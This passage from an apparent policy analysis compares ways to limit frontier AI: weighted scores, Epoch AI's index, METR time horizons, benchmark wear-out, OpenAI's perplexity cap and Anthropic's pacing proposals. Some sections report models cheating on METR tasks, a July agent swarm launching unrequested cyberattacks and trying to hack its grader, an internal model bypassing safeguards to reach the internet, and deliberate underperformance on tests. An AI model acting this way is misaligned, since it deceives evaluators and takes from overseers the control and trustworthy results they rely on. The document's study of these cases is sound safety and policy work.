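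The word "expected" is a bigger problem. PauseAI wants to stop a run before it produces a dangerous model, so somebody has to forecast the score. Scholefield and colleagues note that PauseAI itself warned that capabilities are hard to predict and that this part of its threshold might be hard to enforce. Particular abilities can improve suddenly as compute grows, whereas prediction error falls fairly smoothly, which is one attraction of OpenAI's proposal to limit perplexity. Pistillo and colleagues give the example of early versions of GPT-3, which could do almost no arithmetic until the ability seemed to appear suddenly at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers attribute such jumps to scoring that gives no credit for nearly correct answers, but an official would still have to forecast the jumps if the benchmark were scored that way. MMLU may be among the easier scores to forecast, because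 it averages 57 subjects and so probably rises more steadily than any one skill.

PauseAI has kept revising the proposal and has always treated tests as insufficient. Notes on the April 2026 version quote a provision that would let a large enough coalition of countries veto the deployment of a superhuman system even if it was safe, so no test score could guarantee deployment (PauseAI (2026)).

### Watson's weighted score

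A regulator that distrusts any single measure can combine several. Watson, in *Beyond Compute*, a 2025 conference paper, proposes to score a model on 13 dimensions, for example from 0 to 10, multiply each score by a weight, and add up the results. The weights are:

| Weight of each | Dimensions |
|---|---|
| 11% | Emergent capabilities (including benchmark results); autonomy |
| 9% | Algorithmic efficiency; compute needed for inference; openness of code and methods |
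| 8% | Value alignment; deceptiveness |
| 7% | Training compute; architecture and size; novel designs and hardware |
| 6% | Use of distributed training |
| 4% | Training data; tool use |

Watson is responding to the complaints about compute thresholds described in earlier sections, and the list covers much of what those thresholds miss, such as inference, tools and efficiency. It also includes things a capability test would not detect, such as whether the developer has released the code.

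Any weighted average lets low scores offset high ones, which makes it a poor way to look for danger when one extreme ability may be enough to cause it. Suppose a model scores 10 for emergent capabilities and 10 for autonomy, which together have a weight of 0.22, and 2 for everything else. Its total is 10 × 0.22 + 2 × 0.78 = 3.76. A mediocre model that scores 4 on every dimension gets 4.0, so a regulator using this score would worry more about the mediocre model. A rule that gave the highest single score more influence would avoid this.

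A higher score may not call for more scrutiny on every dimension, either. Watson describes value alignment as a measure of how well a system's goals match human values. If a well-aligned model earned 10 for this, the formula would add 0.8 to its total, and a high total is presumably what attracts scrutiny. The scale for that item would have to be reversed, which the paper doesn't specify. Watson also doesn't justify the weights or set a total at which duties would begin. Experts would have to agree on whether a model's autonomy deserved a 6 or a 7, and a company near a legal threshold would dispute the scores.

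The framework is more useful as a checklist for officials, like Annex XIII, than as a single number. A law that reduced it to a number would need a more principled way to combine the parts.

### An index fitted to many benchmarks

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines benchmarks without choosing weights by hand. It borrows a method from educational testing, where examiners have long had to compare students who sat different papers. Each model has a capability, c, and each benchmark has a difficulty, d, and a steepness, s, which describes how sharply scores rise with capability. The expected score is

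score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s × (c − d)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent. Epoch AI collects the published scores of many models on many benchmarks. Most of the benchmarks have scores for only some of the models. Epoch AI finds the values of c, d and s that best fit all the scores, then converts the capabilities to index points. GPT-4 has about 126 points, GPT-5 has 150, and GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, has 167.

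Because the values are fitted together, new data can change old ones. For example, if a model scores 73 per cent on a benchmark with a difficulty of 0 and a steepness of 1, the formula gives it a capability of about 1. Suppose it then scores 50 per cent on a second benchmark with the same steepness and a difficulty of 0.6, based on other models' results. That score alone suggests a capability of 0.6, and the best fit to both scores is roughly 0.8. The model's estimated capability has fallen by a fifth, although the model hasn't changed. In practice, the benchmarks' difficulties would also shift a little, as would the values for every other model that took either test.

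Epoch AI scored OpenAI's o1 model at 142.3 in one edition of its index and 142.7 in a later one. Under a cap of 142.5, the revision would have made o1 illegal. The difference is only about ten days of progress at the rate of 14 points a year that Epoch AI has measured at the frontier since 2024. An agency could deal with such revisions by naming one edition of the index in the law, or by letting models that were legal at release stay legal.

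Naming one edition would cause a worse problem over time, because its benchmarks would become too easy. Near the top of a benchmark, small differences in score produce large differences in estimated capability. Going from 98 to 99 per cent raises the estimate by about as much as going from 50 to 67 per cent, so two or three faulty questions could decide whether a strong model was legal. An agency would therefore have to keep adding harder benchmarks, and each addition would change the earlier values slightly. The agency would also be choosing which abilities the index measured, which matters when developers are good at different things.

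An index of this kind is also designed to measure general capability, so a regulator worried about biological weapons would learn from it only that a model was strong overall.

### METR's time horizon

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures them in a unit that people outside the field can understand. Its time horizon is the length of task, by the time a skilled person needs for it, that a model completes half the time. METR gets people with the relevant skills to do the tasks, or estimates how long they would take, and then has a model attempt them, mostly in software and research. It fits a curve to the results, which can be written as

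chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^k)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the model's time horizon, and k describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half.

According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), GPT-4 had a time horizon of 3.5 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, had one of about 12 hours. A limit on time horizon would appeal to lawmakers because a legislature could debate a rule such as "no model that can do more than a day's skilled work by itself." Time horizon also measures autonomy, which matters to people who fear losing control of AI.

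However, the estimate is sensitive to how testers score the tasks. Suppose k is 1 and a model succeeds at half of its 16-hour tasks, so its horizon is 16 hours. If the testers then decide that it succeeded at 60 per cent of them, and at correspondingly more of the shorter and longer tasks, its horizon rises by half, to 24 hours.

In June 2026 METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that it sometimes cheated, getting a pass in a way that the task didn't allow. The horizon then depended on how METR counted those attempts. Under a hypothetical cap of 24 hours, the readings would have had these results:

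| How cheated attempts count | Time horizon | Under a 24-hour cap |
|---|---|---|
| As failures | 11.3 hours | Legal, at less than half the cap |
| Not at all | About 71 hours | Illegal, at about three times the cap |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Illegal, at more than eleven times the cap |

The highest reading is about 24 times the lowest. The seismic estimates disputed in the 1980s were uncertain by a factor of two. Anthropic estimated in June 2026 that time horizons were doubling roughly every four months. At that rate, the gap between the readings equals about a year and a half of progress.

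None of the ways of counting cheated attempts is clearly right. Counting them as failures makes sense because a model that cheats hasn't shown that it can do the work, but it might have done the work honestly if it had been unable to cheat. Leaving them out makes the horizon too long if the model cheats mostly on tasks that it can't otherwise do, because this removes attempts it would have failed. Counting them as successes gives credit for work that the model didn't do, although finding a hole in the scoring takes some skill, and a regulator might worry about that skill more than about the original task.

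If a legal cap counted cheated attempts as failures, a developer who trained its model to stop cheating could raise the model's measured horizon and push it over the limit. The law would then discourage an improvement that nearly everyone wants.

METR did not regard the June figures as robust. It had warned in May that its current tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, because too few of them are that long. A 24-hour cap would therefore be higher than METR could reliably measure, and longer tasks are expensive to make because someone has to establish how long they take a person. METR also corrected its method in March 2026, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20 per cent. That correction could have moved a model from 28 hours to about 22, making it legal under a 24-hour cap.

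The time horizon is better suited to a trigger well inside the measurable range, such as a requirement to run further tests once a model reaches 4 hours. By late 2026, every leading model would be above that threshold.

### How a benchmark wears out

SWE-bench Verified was for some time the standard test of whether a model could fix real software. It has 500 problems taken from public Python projects. The model gets the code and a description of a fault, and has to change the code so that it passes hidden tests. OpenAI introduced this version in 2024 after human reviewers removed unsuitable problems from a larger collection, so it was more carefully checked than most benchmarks.

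In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of a coding benchmark and concluded that it no longer usefully measured coding ability. The best models had reached about 80 per cent and were improving slowly. The audit examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4 per cent of them had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. Those roughly 82 problems make up 16 per cent of the benchmark, so a model that fixed every fault correctly, without knowing what the hidden tests demanded, might score only about 84 per cent. Flawed tests therefore accounted for much of the gap between the best models and a perfect score.

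The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training. This is hard to prevent, because the projects and their programmers' eventual repairs are public. A model that has memorised a repair can pass even a flawed test, so the highest scores may go to the models that have memorised the most. Epoch AI's page *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September.

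Suppose a law had capped scores on this benchmark at 85 per cent when it was new. Hardly any model could have exceeded the cap through skill alone, so the law would have permitted models much better at programming than its drafters intended. The models most likely to exceed it would have been those that had seen the answers. Nobody knew this until the audit, about a year and a half after the benchmark appeared.

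An agency could prevent most leaks by keeping its questions secret. It would then have to run the tests on computers the developer couldn't monitor, or the developer would see the questions during the first test. Secret questions are also harder for outsiders to check for flaws, and a developer whose model failed by one point would demand to see them. The agency would have to replace the questions regularly anyway, and show each time that the new set was as difficult as the old one. Examination boards do this for students, whose abilities change much less from year to year than those of AI models.

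A developer could also train a model to do badly on the tests, or the model itself could underperform on purpose.

### What a test result can justify

Officials may not know what to do with the results of even a sound benchmark. Scholefield and colleagues describe researcher Luca Righetti's argument that a model that fails a test for a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes isn't necessarily dangerous. A model may answer biology questions very well and still be unable to help an amateur make a weapon. Righetti would start from evidence that would convince policymakers and the public, such as a controlled trial in which untrained people try to make a pathogen with and without a model's help, and then look for cheaper tests that approximate it.

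Such a trial takes months and might be dangerous. But its result could justify an expensive decision, such as stopping a company from releasing a model, better than any multiple-choice test score could. The cheaper tests would be good enough for choosing which models to put through the trial.

Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, who proposed the global compute cap, would reverse the burden of proof and require developers to provide "affirmative evidence of safety". The EU has put a similar burden on companies that want to escape the presumption, but they only have to show that their model is weaker than the leading ones. Showing that a strong model is safe is much harder, and the UK's AI Security Institute has stated that its tests can't certify a model as safe. Al Ramiah and colleagues would use broad tests to recalibrate a compute threshold, but even for that they ask for a substantial safety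 margin because the tests are so imprecise.

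## OpenAI's proposal for common limits based on perplexity

OpenAI has proposed a limit on how accurately a model predicts text. Developers already measure this as perplexity throughout pretraining, and it needs no test questions. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November 2026, Pachocki reported the perplexity of OpenAI's models from GPT-3.5 onwards. He asked other developers to adopt perplexity as a basis for shared safety standards, although he knew competitors would learn from the figures where OpenAI stood.

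Pachocki wants frontier developers to agree on how to test the next generation of models, and how to look for flaws in their safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe), by the time anyone uses the first of these models. He also wants them to commit to common limits "based on perplexity and other measurements". Developers would not cross the first limit until people could monitor and understand AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone. Further limits, each with its own conditions, would follow.

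His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read a reasoning model's written steps for signs that the model intends to misbehave, for instance by manipulating a user. *Monitor AI's Decision-Making Black Box* (Crouse, 2025) describes a July 2025 paper in which researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other institutions recommended this kind of monitoring but warned that it might be fragile. Models may not always need to reason in writing, and what they write may not be accurate. Pachocki expects today's main auditing methods to get worse as models improve, and expects models to notice more often when someone is testing them.

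The limit would therefore be a hard cap that developers could lift by making progress on safety. The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* notes that Pachocki didn't specify an initial limit or a date. Yo Shavit, Boaz Barak and Joshua Achiam of OpenAI said soon afterwards that the company wasn't making a specific proposal, according to Davidmanheim. A finished agreement would also have to settle what happens when a developer refuses to join, since the 14-inch gun limit ended over that question.

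### From probabilities to a score

Testers measure log-perplexity on a text that the model hasn't trained on. As a formula, the score is

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n

where p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens that actually came next, n is the number of tokens and ln is the natural logarithm. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, uses the sentence "I really like chocolate" as an example. The model sees the first three words, and the tester checks what probability it gave to "chocolate". If that was 0.25, the token adds 1.39 to the total. If it was 0.9, the token adds only 0.11.

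Perplexity is e raised to the power of this score. It is roughly the number of equally likely options the model is choosing between, so a perplexity of 2 means the model's predictions are on average as uncertain as a coin toss.

The conversion depends on the base of the logarithm. *Perplexity of a probability distribution*, a page of notes, gives the formula as a power of 2, which is correct for scores in bits. According to Raschka, OpenAI's scores use the natural logarithm. This is also the usual convention for cross-entropy loss, which Pachocki treats as equivalent. Using 2 instead of e would convert GPT-4's score of 0.91 to a perplexity of 1.88 rather than 2.48.

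The table converts the published values. The abilities come from the list in Free Press Journal, and the probabilities are geometric averages.

| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Average probability of the correct token | What OpenAI associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% | GPT-3.5, fluent conversation |
| 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% | GPT-4, useful chain-of-thought reasoning |
| Below 0.80 | Below 2.23 | Over 45% | Major new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
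| 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% | Answers to long-standing mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | 50% to 51% | Further major abilities, not yet known |

A lower score is better, so a model would break a limit of 0.70 by scoring below it.

These small differences add up over many tokens. Pachocki describes a language model as a compressor, because a good predictor can shorten stored text by using fewer bits for the tokens it rates as likely. At GPT-4's score, 1,000 tokens would take about 1,310 bits. At 0.76 they would take about 1,100, and at 0.68 about 980.

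The text OpenAI uses comes from its own internal code, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026). Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes it as a fixed snapshot that the company keeps out of training. Old and new models are therefore scored on the same text, and no other developer is likely to have trained on it. But outsiders can't check the result, and the scores apply only to this kind of text. Code is very repetitive, so it is easier to predict than prose. On general web text, an influential 2022 estimate put the best possible score at about 1.7 per token, far above anything in the table.

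### Why Pachocki would limit prediction

Pachocki starts from the view that most of a model's ability comes from the predictor. GPT-2 was the first OpenAI model that could consistently write coherent paragraphs, and GPT-3 could learn a task from a few examples in its prompt, though nobody had designed them for these abilities. If new abilities mainly come from better prediction, a limit on prediction also covers abilities that nobody has thought to test for. This is the proposal's biggest advantage over the benchmark limits described in the previous section.

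Some outside research supports this. Researchers who trained models of very different sizes on the same text found that on some tasks a model does little better than chance until its prediction error falls below a certain level, and that this level is similar for large and small models. OpenAI's own evidence is more anecdotal. It had been giving its models open mathematical problems for over a year when it switched to a model that scored about 0.76. Pachocki says that answers to long-standing questions then arrived one after another in a single Slack thread. The upgrade may also have included better post-training, so this doesn't prove that the ability came from reaching 0.76.

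Pachocki wants limits soon because he thinks AI systems could find a great many fundamental improvements to pretraining "as soon as 2027". According to Free Press Journal, a footnote to his essay says that OpenAI's prediction error fell steeply in 2026. The company attributes this mainly to years of research and spending on compute, and only partly to automation, although AI contributed to the design of its latest models. Pachocki expects AI to help with monitoring too, but not fast enough to keep up. A limit on prediction error would apply equally whether people or machines found the improvements.

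Like a fixed benchmark score, a perplexity limit also wouldn't loosen as training methods improved. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, speaking personally, made a similar point in a comment quoted by thezvi. Tenobrus wasn't sure perplexity was exactly the right measure but thought it "directionally much better than just compute", because much of the recent speed-up in AI research seems to come from using compute more efficiently. Ajeya Cotra, also of METR, called perplexity a natural measure to track and limit, and hoped other companies would publish their scores.

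A perplexity limit would also be practical to enforce during training. Developers track the model's prediction error throughout a run, and it usually falls smoothly, so a company could see a model approaching the limit and stop. PauseAI's limit on expected MMLU scores, by contrast, depends on a forecast.

OpenAI's chart plots scores against dates, so an outsider can't tell how much of the fall in scores came from more efficient methods and how much came from buying more chips. Raschka would like to see the same scores plotted against training compute.

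### The years a cap would have missed

Pachocki concedes that perplexity doesn't measure progress outside pretraining. For example, chain-of-thought reasoning greatly improves what a model can do but doesn't lower its perplexity. The test requires the model to give a probability for each next token of a fixed text without first writing out its reasoning.

The size of this gap is visible in OpenAI's own chart, where thezvi saw little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. Suppose developers had agreed in early 2023 not to go below 0.90, just past GPT-4's score. On thezvi's reading, the limit would hardly have hindered OpenAI in building models up to GPT-5.2. Yet Epoch AI's index of capabilities rose from about 126 points for GPT-4 to 150 for GPT-5, which preceded GPT-5.2. The limit might well have blocked GPT-4.5, which was weaker than GPT-5.2, because it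 was larger and predicted text better.

Zach Stein-Perlman, replying to Davidmanheim, asked whether OpenAI was suggesting that developers should be free to do any amount of post-training. Davidmanheim agreed that a limit on pretraining alone is "fundamentally insufficient". Pachocki wrote that the limits should also use other measurements, and a limit on test scores after post-training could fill the gap. But the tests would have to cover most of what post-training adds, and they would have the problems of leaked questions and saturated benchmarks that perplexity was supposed to avoid.

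One argument for the proposal is that post-training can only draw out what the base model already contains. Raschka says roughly that pretraining gives a model knowledge, post-training lets it use that knowledge, and the software around the model lets it apply the knowledge to tasks. If so, a limit on the base model would eventually limit everything built on it, though experience from 2023 to 2025 suggests this can take a long time. A limit would also restrict developers more now than it would have then. According to thezvi, pretraining at OpenAI began to improve again with GPT-5.3, and GPT-6.2 was a very large advance on GPT-5.2, with an internal model further ahead still.

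### What a given score means

Pachocki also admits that perplexity doesn't correspond directly to any task that people care about. This is because it averages over all tokens, so every bracket and comma counts as much as a token that decides whether a program works. Suppose a file of 1,000 tokens contains one that matters, such as the sign that decides whether a program adds or subtracts. A model that gives the correct sign a probability of 1 per cent instead of 99 per cent will write a broken program, but its average loss over the file rises by less than 0.005 nats.

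Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, replied to OpenAI's chart that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which scores. Pachocki also stresses that the connection was not obvious in advance, and he doesn't know which abilities to expect between 0.68 and 0.70, a range he extrapolated from recent progress. Any number chosen for a first limit would therefore be a guess about where the danger begins.

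A guessed limit could still be useful. Developers know fairly well what models scoring above 0.76 can do, because many people have used them, but they know much less about models scoring well below that. A limit just under the best existing score would keep developers close to what they already understand, and no one would have to claim that 0.70 was dangerous and 0.71 was safe. The choice of limit would depend on how much unfamiliar ability people were willing to accept at one time.

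*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, a 2026 conference paper, raises a more theoretical objection. It proves that if a compact model of the usual transformer type predicts at least one sequence accurately and confidently, there must be another sequence on which it has very low perplexity and is still wrong. The paper is mainly about choosing the better of two models, and it shows that perplexity can favour the wrong one. We can infer little about average perplexity over a large body of real code from the existence of such sequences, so this objection is weaker than the one about post-training. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* also reports that Google DeepMind researchers think a low score doesn't prove accuracy.

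### Tokens and small samples

As Davidmanheim pointed out, Anthropic cuts text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its scores. Suppose two developers' models predict the same 1,000 words equally well, with a total error of 988. One splits the text into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,700:

988 ÷ 1,300 = 0.76

988 ÷ 1,700 = 0.58

With a limit of 0.70, the first developer may continue, but the second has already broken the rule. Dividing the total by something that doesn't depend on the tokens, such as the number of characters, fixes this. If the passage has 6,000 characters, both models score 0.165 per character. OpenAI's staff replied to Davidmanheim that such an adjustment is not hard, and for a single text they are right. He answered that people acting in good faith wouldn't leave their rivals to explain why a rule needed adjusting to be fair.

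thezvi reports a similar concern about OpenAI's own curve. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used the same set of tokens, but GPT-4o uses a larger one, which usually splits text into fewer tokens. If the chart doesn't correct for this and the newer set produced 5 per cent fewer tokens, a model that predicted exactly as well as GPT-4 would score 0.96 instead of 0.91. Some real progress after GPT-4 would then not show on the chart, and the flat part of the curve would be partly a measurement error.

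Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford who has written about how AI scales with compute, suspects that the curve's shape may be an artefact of this general kind. Thezvi doubts it but thinks it possible, and notes that OpenAI admits the held-out dataset is small. Errors vary a lot from token to token. If they typically differ from their average by about 2, a score from 10,000 independent tokens is uncertain by 2 ÷ √10,000, or 0.02, which is the whole width of the window between 0.68 and 0.70. A million tokens would reduce the uncertainty to 0.002. Tokens in the same file aren't independent, so the true uncertainty would be larger in both cases. The problem shrinks when OpenAI compares its models on the same text, because a hard token is usually hard for all of them, but it would return if each developer used its own text.

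### The unknown floor

No model can reach a score of zero, because nobody could predict every choice a programmer makes. The lowest possible score is the amount of real unpredictability in the text, and Pachocki says OpenAI doesn't know what that amount is. As models approach it, he expects scores to fall more slowly and each small drop to bring a larger increase in ability.

Limits would therefore have to come closer together as models improved, by an amount that depends on the floor. The table shows how much of the remaining error a model would remove by improving from 0.76 to 0.68:

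| If the floor is | Error above the floor at 0.76 | Error above the floor at 0.68 | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.18 | 31% |
| 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 50% |
| 0.65 | 0.11 | 0.03 | 73% |

The drop from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 was also 0.08. If the floor is 0.65, the next drop of that size could be a much greater change, and a limit at 0.68 would be far too generous. Measurement error also matters more near the floor. If the floor is 0.65, an error of 0.02 hardly matters at a score of 0.91, but at 0.68 it is two-thirds of the remaining 0.03.

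### Raising the score on purpose

Stein-Perlman thinks developers could easily make a model's perplexity worse while barely harming the abilities that matter. Davidmanheim thinks perplexity is harder to manipulate than most alternatives, though he agrees that a developer could easily manipulate it by sabotaging the score on a known text.

A simple calculation supports Stein-Perlman's point. Suppose a developer multiplies every probability its model produces by 0.9 and spreads the remaining 10 per cent evenly over the whole vocabulary. The score rises by up to 0.105, because −ln 0.9 is 0.105. A model that scored 0.65 would then score about 0.75, but it would still rank the possible tokens in the same order, so its most likely answer would not change. An inspector who could read the code would notice this step, but a developer can get a similar effect through training. "Attention Is All You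 Need", the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, reports training a model this way to improve its translations. The translations improved, but the model's perplexity got worse.

A developer could also change the training data. Raschka expects some future gains in pretraining to come from deciding how much code to include. If the legal test used code, a developer could pretrain on less code, pass the test, and add the rest during post-training.

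### What a shared measurement would require

Developers would need one or more common texts that none of them had trained on. OpenAI's code would be unsuitable, because the company is unlikely to share it and its models may be better suited to the way its own programmers write. A mixture of new code, prose and scientific writing in several languages would be fairer, but somebody would have to decide how much each part counted. A company that trains mostly on code would want code to count for more if it hoped to appear advanced, and for less if it were close to the limit.

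The rules would also have to fix the test conditions, as the MTCR does for a missile's range. They would have to specify how much preceding text the model is given, since more text improves its predictions, and whether it may search for information or reason before predicting. They would also have to specify which version of the model counts, because post-training can make a model worse at predicting raw text, and the line between pretraining and post-training isn't always clear.

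An independent tester would need the probabilities that a model assigns to tokens, which companies often don't release. The tester would have to work inside the company or hold the secret text on computers that the developer couldn't inspect.

Without a common text, companies could calibrate their private texts against each other, much as the United States and the Soviet Union used explosions of known yield to calibrate their seismic estimates. Anyone can run a model with published weights, so each company could test the same published models on its own text. Suppose one of these models scores 1.10 on OpenAI's text and 0.80 on a rival's, and a better one scores 0.95 and 0.70. A fall of 0.15 on OpenAI's text matches a fall of 0.10 on the rival's, so a limit of 0.70 for OpenAI would correspond to about 0.53 for the rival. This requires extrapolating well beyond the published models, since the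 strongest models are secret. The conversion might also differ between companies whose training data differed, as the bias in seismic estimates differed between parts of the Soviet test site.

Thezvi thinks that scores needn't be comparable between companies at first, because the change from one model to the next within a company is the most useful thing to know. That would be enough for a trigger, such as extra testing after a large improvement, but not for a common hard cap, which has to treat rivals equally.

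### "Evolving limits"

Eight days after Pachocki's essay, *People must remain in control of the future*, by OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman, went further by proposing "evolving limits" on how intelligent superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could rise as safety techniques improve and human abilities grow. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. The criteria for the first threshold would concern how well people can monitor the models.

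Pachocki's limit would end once monitoring was good enough. Altman and Brockman argue that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI, one that reliably wanted what people wanted, if it were vastly beyond their understanding. On that view, some limit would remain after the safety problem was solved.

OpenAI's proposal describes perplexity as "our closest approximation of model IQ" and would use it alongside other evaluations. But an IQ score compares a person with other people, and OpenAI's perplexity scores include no human result. The nearest equivalent is an experiment that Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, published in 1951. He had people guess the next letter of English texts and estimated that each letter carried between 0.6 and 1.3 bits of information. Language models had reached about 0.67 bits per character on web text by 2022. The comparison is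 rough because the texts were different, but models were probably predicting text about as well as people years before anyone called them superintelligent. A limit relative to people would need some other measure of human ability.

Altman and Brockman accept that any standard will require judgement and must suit different technical approaches. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) quotes Altman as calling the plan "a high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot. OpenAI also has a commercial reason to want common rules. It says its pause in September put it at a real competitive disadvantage, and shared limits would place a similar burden on its rivals. The proposal may still be sincere, but a rival might fairly ask why OpenAI should choose the measure.

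### Replies from rivals and governments

The Vanguard USA found no mention of another developer agreeing to the proposal in Pachocki's essay or in TechCrunch's report on it. Microsoft's head of AI said that scores from different laboratories aren't directly comparable, according to PYMNTS. The Google DeepMind researchers who questioned the measure's accuracy weren't giving Google's position on a limit.

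Thezvi writes that Anthropic has said it prefers evaluations of capability, and complains that it hasn't named a specific alternative. He wants Anthropic and Google to publish their own scores. Nathan Calvin, who works on AI policy, suspects that an unredacted METR report on Anthropic already contains equivalent figures, though he says he has no private information. Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'* reports that on the day Altman and Brockman published their post, Dario Amodei called for laws requiring risk assessments, independent testing and oversight of advanced AI. Independent testers with legal powers could use perplexity or another measure equally well.

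Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* quotes Altman as saying that a discussion of perplexity could further the goals of September's White House accord, in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others promised to develop safety standards. The accord isn't legally enforceable, and President Trump opposes broad restrictions on AI development. According to the Straits Times, he may clash with the Congress that Democrats won in November's elections, where some lawmakers are discussing a Senate committee to coordinate AI policy.

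## Limits on the speed of progress

A limit can also apply to how fast AI improves. Models would still get better, but people would have longer to study each one before a stronger one replaced it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued for this in two essays, the second published on 30 November 2026.

### Amodei's September essay

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down. He wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI, which the industry calls recursive self-improvement. The other reason was an incident in July, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for and tried to hack the program grading them. Amodei feared that a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12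 months.

He saw little point in a pause in 2023, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. He now thinks an extra year or two of safety research before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk.

Amodei's plan had three steps. Companies would first give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, so that the evaluators could check any promise to slow down. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". Some of this would need government support for legal reasons, presumably because competitors who agree to slow down may break antitrust law. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development* (Singh, 2026) reports that this agreement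 might include a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement. He committed Anthropic to the first step and left companies and governments to settle the pace.

### A waiting period for new models

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and "pacing the frontier". According to *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter summary, the law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, and government or licensed testers could block a model's release and even its training.

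The speed limit is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use "a frontier AI model with significantly greater capabilities" to make future frontier models more capable, according to a passage quoted in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026). A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

This rule restricts one cause of fast progress, so inspectors wouldn't have to measure speed. They would only have to establish when training ended and how the company used the model afterwards. Both could be disputed. Developers often continue post-training for months after a model first works, so the end of training is partly a matter of choice, and "significantly" would need a definition. A company could also still make a large advance by other means, such as buying more chips.

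The effect would depend on how often a company finishes a better model. Suppose it does so every 45 days. With a 14-day wait, its researchers would use the previous model for two weeks and then switch to the new one. With a 90-day wait, the best model they could use would always be two generations behind the latest. The 45-day interval may be realistic, since The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October.

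Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who wants AI companies to stop altogether, calculated how long such waits would delay a loss of control. If it came after six more generations of models, six waits of 14 days would delay it by 84 days, and six waits of 90 days would delay it by about a year and a half, roughly the amount of time Amodei hopes for. But Häggström assumes that all progress stops during each wait. In practice researchers would keep working with older models, so the real delay would be shorter.

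The fifth element is closer to a conditional cap than to a speed limit. It would mean "blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds" unless safety and security had improved to match, as quoted in WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Pachocki's proposal is similar.

### Anthropic's delay and OpenAI's pause

Anthropic has itself adopted a shorter wait. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research that would make later models more capable, though it may use the model for safety and security work. Amodei calls this an experiment and says the company may lengthen the wait. He has not offered to adopt the 60 to 90 days without a law that binds his competitors.

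Anthropic also postponed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that no safety incident prompted the delay and that the company will extend it if it isn't satisfied by January. In the meantime Anthropic moved staff to security work and fixed over 18,000 security issues. It also paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. Amodei considers six weeks substantial because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

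Outsiders can't easily check any of this. Tech Trenches' critical blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see pretraining begin. But Anthropic had already told investors in an October filing that it had delayed pretraining by more than a month, and a false statement there could have legal consequences, so the blogger believes the schedule did change in some way. The 14-day rule is harder to verify because Anthropic decides which research counts as safety work. Embedded evaluators might be able to check, but thezvi writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that developers have not given them the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

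In September, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating most of its capable models after an internal model bypassed security safeguards and accessed the internet without permission, according to Business Standard. The Associated Press reported that month that the company would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* describes a separate pause of about two weeks in the training of GPT-6 Astra.

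OpenAI stopped work already under way, whereas Anthropic postponed one training run and continued the rest of its business, releasing two new models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, on 9 November. Each company decided for itself when to stop and when it would be ready to continue. Neither measure limits how fast the company may go afterwards, so a developer could make up some of the lost time with a larger run.

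### Measuring the speed of progress

A limit on the rate of progress would require a way to measure that rate. Anthropic has published an index that may look suitable, which tracks how much of its AI research Claude "leads" under human supervision. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company put this share at under 1 per cent in February and 26 per cent in August, and acknowledged that its own models had made the ratings.

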